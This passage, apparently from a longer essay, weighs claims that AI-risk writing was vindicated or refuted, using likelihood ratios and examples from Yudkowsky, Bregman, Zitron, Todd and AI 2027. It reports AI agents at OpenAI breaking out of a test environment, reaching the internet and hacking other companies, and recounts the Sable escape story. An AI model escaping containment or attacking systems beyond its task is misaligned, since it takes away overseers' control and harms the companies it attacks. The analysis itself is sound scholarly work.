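The July 2026 incident, in which models attacked Hugging Face during a hacking test, is also relevant. Barnett wrote in 2023 that he did not expect near-future AIs to fail dramatically at filling a cauldron or at similar tasks, and the attack may look like the broom flooding the room. Whether it counts against him depends on how the models would have answered if asked about it beforehand. If they would have approved of the attack, their judgement of what people wanted was poor, and specification is harder than Barnett thought. If they would have said that nobody wanted it, they had the right information and did not act on it, which supports the claim about motivation.

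## Weighing later claims of vindication and refutation

When a commitment clearly came true, how much credit the author deserves depends on what other people expected. If Yudkowsky's critics predicted the same event, it is no reason to prefer his view to theirs, however sure of it he was.

### The likelihood ratio

Statisticians measure how far an outcome supports one view over another with the likelihood ratio:

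P(outcome | text's view) / P(outcome | rival view)

To weigh a claim that an outcome vindicated or refuted a text, a reader can estimate how likely the outcome was if the text's view is right and how likely it was if a rival view is right. Dividing the first probability by the second gives a ratio. The reader can then multiply their earlier odds for the text's view against the rival by this ratio to get the odds they should hold now.

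Suppose an event had an 80% chance under an essay's view, and it happened. If it had a 60% chance under the rival view, the likelihood ratio is 0.8 / 0.6, or about 1.3. A reader who had found the two views equally plausible should now assign the essay's view a probability of 57%, which is too small an increase to count as vindication. If the event had only a 10% chance under the rival view, the ratio is 8, and the same reader should assign the essay's view 89%.

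If the event doesn't happen, the same probabilities give a ratio of 0.2 / 0.4 = 0.5 in the first case and 0.2 / 0.9, or about 0.22, in the second. An author who wants eightfold credit for a success therefore has to accept a more than fourfold penalty for a failure.

The probabilities of the event implied by the text and held by its rivals should both come from records of the time, because both tend to drift once people know the outcome. Suppose the records support 0.6 for the text and 0.4 for its rivals, a ratio of 1.5. After the event, readers see more confidence in the text and raise its probability to 0.8. They also forget the rivals who expected the event and remember those who dismissed it, so the rivals' probability falls to 0.2 and the ratio rises to 4. Forgetting rivals changed the ratio more here, and it is potentially the worse error. Raising the text's probability from 0.6 to its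 maximum of 1 multiplies the ratio by only 1.67, but the ratio grows without limit as the rivals' probability falls towards zero.

Critics can make the opposite mistake by claiming that the July 2026 incident was obvious in advance. They also need a record of somebody expecting it.

In practice few texts or rivals supply usable probabilities, but four questions get at the same thing:

1. Does the person making the claim quote the passage and date it? Without the passage, nobody can estimate the first number.
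2. Did rivals expect the same? This is the second number.
3. Did the event happen by the mechanism the author described? If not, the author may have been right for a reason that supports somebody else's view.
4. How many of the author's other commitments failed? Three commitments with ratios of 8, 0.5 and 0.4 have a combined ratio of only 1.6 if they are independent, and someone who mentions only the first makes the author look five times better.

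### The OpenAI break-out and a book from the year before

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* came out in September 2025. A year later, Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien (2026) reviewed what had happened since to "consider how the book aged" in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer*. Their recap includes AI agents breaking loose inside OpenAI in May 2026, reaching the internet, and hacking other companies in July.

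These events can't confirm the book's thesis, which is about superintelligence. They might support the theory behind it, but then someone has to estimate how likely the theory made them. The best record of what the group believed just beforehand is probably *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025), an introduction to extinction risk that several people at MIRI, including Yudkowsky and Soares, posted in August 2025. *The Problem* says that a superintelligence would be "very likely" to show goal-oriented behaviour, and that its goals would very likely be wrong. It gives no probability that a weaker system would break out of a test environment within a year. A scorer has to infer one, and careful readers could infer anything from 30% to 70%.

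The book also contains a story about an AI called Sable that escapes its developers' control and eventually kills everyone. The story commits its authors to few predictions, but it shows what kind of accident they had in mind. AI in Context's *Differences between the Sable scenario in If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a set of notes for a video version, is a useful record of the plot because it existed by April 2026, before the break-out. In the book, Sable's developers give it a large collection of maths problems, and it reasons in raw numerical vectors instead of words.

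The real events began in a similar way. According to *The Rise and Fall of Agent Civilizations* (Patel, 2026), OpenAI was training a model to work with other agents and to keep trying when a task seemed impossible, such as disproving conjectures that had stood for decades. OpenAI sometimes mistakenly gave it tasks that really were impossible, for example because they needed internet access that the model didn't have. The model then tried to hack its way out. An AI that breaks its bounds to get something it needs for a task is close to what Omohundro described in 2008, so the mechanism gets a fairly good mark.

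How much this break-out favours MIRI's view depends on what holders of each view are assumed to have known about the model's training. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a break-out of this kind by late 2026 had a 50% chance on MIRI's view and a 20% chance on a rival view, on which AIs mostly do what their training rewards. The break-out would then favour MIRI's view by a likelihood ratio of 2.5. But if holders of both views had known that OpenAI was training a model never to give up and sometimes setting it impossible tasks, they might have said 70% and 50%, for a ratio of 1.4. Most of the surprise would then come from how OpenAI trained the model, which neither view was about.

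The ratio also depends on how the scorer words the outcome. Patel wrote of "secret AI civilizations" that rose and fell inside OpenAI, a description Yudkowsky and colleagues repeated in their recap. The neuroscientist Anil Seth agreed that the agents had done "unexpectedly bad things" and that the tests needed better containment, but he called Patel's account "dangerously misleading" because of its language. Marcus (2026) took Seth's side in *Dwarkesh Patels's wildly popular but dangerously misleading account*. Hardly any rival would have given a chance to "AIs found a secret civilization", but more might have accepted "agents without internet access break out to get it, and share notes on how". A scorer should settle on wording that both sides accept before asking how likely each side thought the outcome was.

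Soares has since made a forecast that will be much easier to score. According to *Ex–Google engineer Nate Soares hasn't added to his 401(k) in a decade* (Gioino, 2026), he thinks it more likely than not that humanity has less than ten years left. Unlike the book's title, this forecast is unconditional. If people are still around in late 2036, and a rival view had given that a 99% chance, the likelihood ratio of his view to the rival will be at most about 0.5. That would count against his view, though far from decisively. His retirement account is also a record of what he believed, and a better one than most recollections, because he gave something up when he stopped saving.

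### Being right about progress and being right about danger

Rutger Bregman, a Dutch historian, made a much broader vindication claim in November in *Yes, you should panic about AI* (Bregman, 2026). He contrasted reasonable-sounding experts who kept getting AI wrong with alarming ones who had been right "again and again, for over a decade". His best example is Daniel Kokotajlo's 2021 essay "What 2026 Looks Like", which predicted that by 2026 AI agents would browse the web and do tasks on their own, and that hundreds of millions of people would regularly talk to chatbots. When he wrote it, the most advanced model would answer "two" if someone asked how many eyes a foot has.

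Those two predictions do well on the first two questions, because they have a date and few people in 2021 would have agreed with them. But we can't judge the rest of the essay from two successes, and an essay from 2021 can't establish a decade-long record. For the older record, Bregman credits people who assumed the line on a graph of AI progress would keep going up. That might describe Kurzweil or Christiano, but it is a poor description of Yudkowsky, who in 2008 expected progress to come mostly from deep insights. So even if Bregman is right about the people who trusted the graph, he hasn't vindicated the essays on agent foundations.

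A bigger problem is that Bregman compares the pessimists with people who said AI was a hoax. Rapid progress is strong evidence against that view, but almost no evidence against people who expected rapid progress and thought it would go well, since both they and the pessimists would have considered it likely. The three founders of Mechanize, for instance, run an AI company and reject the case for doom. Bregman does say that the pessimists have been right about AI *capabilities*, which is the defensible version of the claim, but readers need other evidence to trust them about catastrophe.

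Bregman also wrote that the world is running five months ahead of *AI 2027*, a month-by-month scenario by Kokotajlo and others that appeared in April 2025. In February 2026, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, by two of the scenario's co-authors (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026), found that most of its qualitative predictions were on schedule, but that quantitative measures were advancing at roughly 65% of the predicted pace. In July, they raised their estimate of the pace to about 75%. At that rate, fifteen months of real time cover about eleven months of the scenario, which puts the world nearly four months behind.

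Both verdicts may be defensible. Bregman relied on one measure, from a November investigation that found Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before and that AI accounted for roughly 80% of the speed-up. Lifland and Kokotajlo averaged many earlier measures, and their result depended on how they did it. They got 58% to 66% by grouping the predictions into categories and a mean of 75% by counting each prediction separately. They reported both results but preferred the first method, although the second was more favorable to them.

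Matthews claimed less in *The AI people have been right a lot*. He went to an effective altruism conference in 2015, found the talk about AI risk alarming for the wrong reasons, and wrote a critical article. His later claim is only that the people he met there were right to be open-minded about AI, and the ratio for that claim is probably large. By his account, hardly any mainstream institution was preparing for AI in 2015, and most computer scientists didn't foresee how far deep learning would go.

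Matthews quotes no passage from 2015, though. His evidence is that people such as Chris Olah, who later co-founded Anthropic, bet their careers on AI, and he admits he doesn't remember everyone he talked to. Someone at the same conference who made an equally bold bet on an idea that failed would be easy to forget. To his credit, he mentioned the Extropians, an earlier circle of technological optimists, as a case where this kind of speculation had gone badly. He is also more credible because he is correcting his own mistake, although, as he discloses, he now works for the funder formerly known as Open Philanthropy.

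He then concludes more broadly that he trusts "this specific community" much more than he did. He supports this with forecasts that Ajeya Cotra and Peter Wildeford made at the end of 2024 about the following year, which he judged very accurate except that they underestimated revenue. Those forecasts are good evidence about Cotra and Wildeford but weak evidence about Bostrom or Yudkowsky, who made a different kind of claim by a different method. Praising a whole community also lets people pick whichever text did best. Barnett and colleagues complained in 2025 that there is "no single text that unifies the AI safety community", so anyone who makes such a claim should name the text they mean.

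### What Yudkowsky meant by neural networks in 2008

The alignment researcher Quintin Pope used the failures to argue in the other direction. In 2023 he responded to a podcast interview in which Yudkowsky had argued that AI was almost certain to end humanity. Pope put the chance of doom at around 5%. One of his arguments was that Yudkowsky had not expected neural networks to work as well as they do. If Yudkowsky had overestimated how hard it was to make AI capable, Pope reasoned, he was probably also overestimating how hard it is to make AI safe.

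The evidence comes from 2008 blog posts in which Yudkowsky wrote that it is hard to build a flying machine if all you understand about flight is that "somehow birds magically fly". He listed several ways people convince themselves they can build an AI without understanding intelligence. He expected two of them to work: duplicating a human brain and evolving an AI by natural selection. He was much less hopeful about running the most advanced neural network algorithms on powerful computers.

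Readers on LessWrong disagreed about which networks Yudkowsky meant. One defender distinguished between enlarging a network that runs a fixed algorithm and enlarging one that an optimiser adjusts until it learns new algorithms. The defender said that Yudkowsky doubted only the first, and that modern language models are examples of the second. The defender admitted not knowing which kinds of network were popular in 2008.

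This defence is hard to accept because Yudkowsky's remark about backpropagation in his 2006 chapter shows that he already knew about networks that learn. He could fairly say that nobody in 2008 had seen anything like today's scale, but the phrase "powerful computers" suggests that he had considered scale and was not impressed.

Another defence is that he was right that it is hard to build an intelligent system without understanding how it works, because an optimiser that understands nothing needs huge amounts of data and computing power. This is true of language models, but it changes his warning from saying that the approach probably wouldn't work to saying that it would need a lot of resources. A critic in the same discussion pointed to the Montgolfier brothers, whose balloon flew even though they wrongly thought that smoke lifted it.

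So the plain reading stands, and the commitment failed. How much this should count against Yudkowsky again depends on which rival views his is compared with. Pope himself observed that veterans of AI research didn't expect neural networks to do so well either. If Yudkowsky's view implied a 10% chance of this outcome and the average researcher's implied 15%, the likelihood ratio is 0.67, which counts only slightly against Yudkowsky. If the rival is someone who thought computing power would be enough and gave the outcome a 60% chance, the ratio is 0.17. Pope can use the second comparison if he names the people who held that view in 2008.

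Pope's extension of the argument from capability to safety is weaker. Yudkowsky misjudged how far people could get by trial and error without a theory, which is relevant to alignment because developers rely on trial and error there too. But engineers could tell straight away when a network failed to recognise a cat, whereas they may not be able to tell that training has failed if a capable model learns to hide its aims. Pope also chose his example because it was a failure, as Garfinkel did with his, so it can't show how often Yudkowsky misjudges difficulty.

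### The sceptics' own record

Sceptics' predictions have been graded less often. The main exception is Ed Zitron, a writer who has argued for years that AI is a bubble. Dan Luu, who had earlier checked Kurzweil's predictions, did the same for 26 of Zitron's. By Bregman's count of Luu's results, all but one were wrong.

Luu's *How accurate have Ed Zitron's AI skeptic predictions been?* examines in detail two claims Zitron made in a November 2024 talk. He called Meta "kind of a dying company" and argued that firms such as Google and Microsoft were pushing AI into everything because they no longer knew how to grow. Meta's revenue rose 22% in 2024, 22% in 2025, and 30% in the first half of 2026. Google's and Microsoft's grew 14% to 23% over the same periods.

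Luu does well on the first question because he gives the date of the talk and Zitron's words. He also addresses the objection that Meta might not have died yet, since "dying" has no deadline. He concedes that someone could argue this, but Zitron also claimed that in 2024 these companies had run out of ways to grow, and we can check that without a deadline. If a company that fits Zitron's description had a 10% chance of growing like this, and a healthy one had an 80% chance, the likelihood ratio is about 0.13.

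Luu also examines the reasoning behind Zitron's predictions. Zitron based his case against Meta on an apparent fall in Facebook's users. The figures came from an outside tracking firm, and Luu considers them too unreliable for this purpose. For Google, Zitron blamed one executive for damaging search. Luu replies that even if this were true, YouTube and the cloud business could have kept the company growing. He keeps this criticism separate from the score, noting that someone could have Zitron's record with reasonable arguments, or be right every time for bad reasons.

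In other respects Luu's method falls short of the standard that should apply to the AI essays. He graded the predictions alone, knew who had made each one, and set the thresholds after the fact. He discloses his biases and says he has no unusual financial stake in AI, but disclosure doesn't remove bias. He picked Zitron because he was the most widely cited sceptic Luu had seen, which is a sensible way to find someone influential but a poor way to learn how sceptics do in general.

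Luu gave Zitron, a sceptic, 1 out of 26, or 4%, and gave Kurzweil, an enthusiast who made the opposite mistake, 7%. The difference could easily be chance. This is evidence that Luu was fair, since he was as hard on the enthusiast as on the sceptic, but it also means that part of each score reflects strict grading. Bregman's remark that Zitron did worse than a dart-throwing chimpanzee has no clear meaning, because a random guesser's score depends on the number of possible outcomes, and a claim like "Meta is dying" doesn't specify them.

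Any grader would count some of Zitron's predictions as failures. In 2025 he wrote that Google's target of 500 million users for its Gemini app was so unrealistic that the chief executive deserved to be fired. A year later the app had 750 million. But the 26 predictions mostly follow from one belief about the AI business, so if each pair has a correlation of 0.5, together they are worth only about two independent tests. Successful forecasts should be discounted in the same way, since Bregman himself says that the people who got AI right made "one spectacularly successful bet".

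Recht (2026), a sceptic, argues in *The Reverent in the Right* that good critics offer diagnoses instead of forecasts. He returned to four critical pieces from a reading list he had made in 2019 and found that their critiques "remain valid", although he says they predate GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI. One of them, David Leslie's article in *Nature*, actually appeared in October 2019, eight months after OpenAI announced GPT-2 but a month before it released the full model.

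More importantly, it is unclear what could have made these critiques invalid. One of them, by the science fiction writer Ted Chiang, treats fear of AI as a way for engineers to avoid their unease about capitalism. That may be true, but it would have been just as true if language models had never worked, so its ratio is 1 and the events of 2026 count neither for nor against it. Recht can't count its survival as a success if he wouldn't count any outcome as a failure.

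Publishing a forecast can help make it come true. One reader of Matthews's essay suggested that early thinking about AI safety may have sped up the race between AI companies, for instance by encouraging the founding of OpenAI, though the reader had not looked into the history. If that happened, the essays were right about a dangerous race partly because people read them, and the race would be weaker evidence for their arguments.

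### "Almost right" and "only the timing was off"

Excuses such as "Meta hasn't died yet" are common among experts of every kind. In *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), the psychologist Philip Tetlock reported on two decades of forecasts by 284 people who commented on politics and economics for a living. He asked some of them to estimate in advance how likely an outcome was if their own view was right and if the strongest rival view was right, which gave him both halves of the likelihood ratio. When the outcome counted against their view, they lowered their confidence in it by much less than their own estimates required.

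Experts whose forecasts had failed explained the failure in several ways. Some said that a condition of the forecast had not been met, or that an outside shock had upset it. Others said that the predicted outcome had almost happened, that only the timing was off, or that they had erred on the safer side. Some who had expected the Soviet Communist Party to stay in power pointed to the coup of August 1991, which might have succeeded if the plotters had been better organised. These defences are suspect because experts used them selectively, and those whose forecasts had come true seldom wondered whether they had almost been wrong.

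Any of these defences can be correct. "Almost right" is legitimate if people who don't share the forecaster's view agree that it was close, and if the forecaster would accept the same defence from a rival. The near miss is itself an outcome, so a scorer can apply the likelihood ratio to it. If the coup was much more likely under the expert's view of the Soviet system than under the rival view, the expert regains some credit, but the original forecast is still marked wrong.

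A forecaster can claim that "only the timing was off" if they wrote beforehand that their main claim didn't depend on the exact timing. Yudkowsky did this in 2008 when he said that even a two-year takeoff would support his core argument. Zitron can't use this defence if he kept writing that the bubble could pop at any moment, because that is mainly a claim about timing. A forecaster who uses this defence should also give a new date, because otherwise they can keep saying the forecast was early indefinitely.

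Even when a timing defence is legitimate, the missed date still counts against the author's view. Suppose he gave an event an 80% chance of happening by 2020, a rival gave it 10%, and it didn't happen by then. The author had given that outcome 20% and the rival 90%, so the likelihood ratio of the author's view to the rival's is about 0.22. The event may still happen later, but that doesn't change the ratio.

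### Scoring direction and pace separately

People usually excuse a forecast as wrong only about timing when the event is late, but in AI, events have lately come earlier than forecast. A survey in December 2024 asked more than a thousand AI researchers when AI would solve an open maths problem on the scale of the Millennium Prize problems. The median answer was about 2054. AI seems to have solved one of the Millennium problems in September 2026, although mathematicians may need several years to validate the result formally. If the result holds up, the typical researcher correctly predicted that AI would solve such a problem but expected it nearly three decades too late.

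Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, graded his own forecasts in a way that keeps the two apart. In March 2025 he had argued that four sources of progress would all keep working through 2028: training on more data, reinforcement learning, giving models longer to think, and building agents out of them. So far they have. Later that year he joined a forecasting panel and gave numbers:

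| Measure | Todd's forecast | What had happened by autumn 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| FrontierMath, a test of very hard maths | 32% by the end of 2026, 97% in 2030 | 40% by the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of task AI completes 80% of the time | 6 hours by the end of 2026 | Passed 3 hours in April 2026, on track |
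| Revenue of the leading AI companies | $225 billion a year by the end of 2026 | OpenAI and Anthropic at $100 billion by July 2026 |

Todd has been right about direction in every case so far. He badly underestimated the pace of progress on both tests, and he may prove too optimistic about revenue. He also gave AI a 7% chance of solving a major open maths problem by the end of 2027.

Todd's rivals differ depending on whether we score direction or pace. In early 2025 nearly every forecaster expected AI to keep improving, so Todd deserves very little credit over them for getting the direction right. He does deserve credit over Zitron, who had declared in 2024 that the technology had peaked. Forecasters differed more on pace. Todd found that superforecasters, people with excellent records of predicting world events, underestimated progress the most, along with the general public. AI experts did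 somewhat better. The heads of AI companies were a little too optimistic, and what they expected in six months took six to eighteen.

Years are a better unit for pace than percentage points, because going from 2% to 4% on a test can take as much progress as going from 10% to 20%. Todd says he hadn't fully appreciated this when he made his early forecasts. His FrontierMath forecast for 2030 was off by only three percentage points, at 97% against 94%, but it was more than three years late.

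*AI 2027* also needs more than one score. Todd estimates that events overall have moved at 70% to 90% of the pace it predicted, close to the later estimate by Lifland and Kokotajlo. The scenario predicted faster change than occurred on most quantities, but it underestimated revenue. It had the largest AI company earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning around $65 billion.
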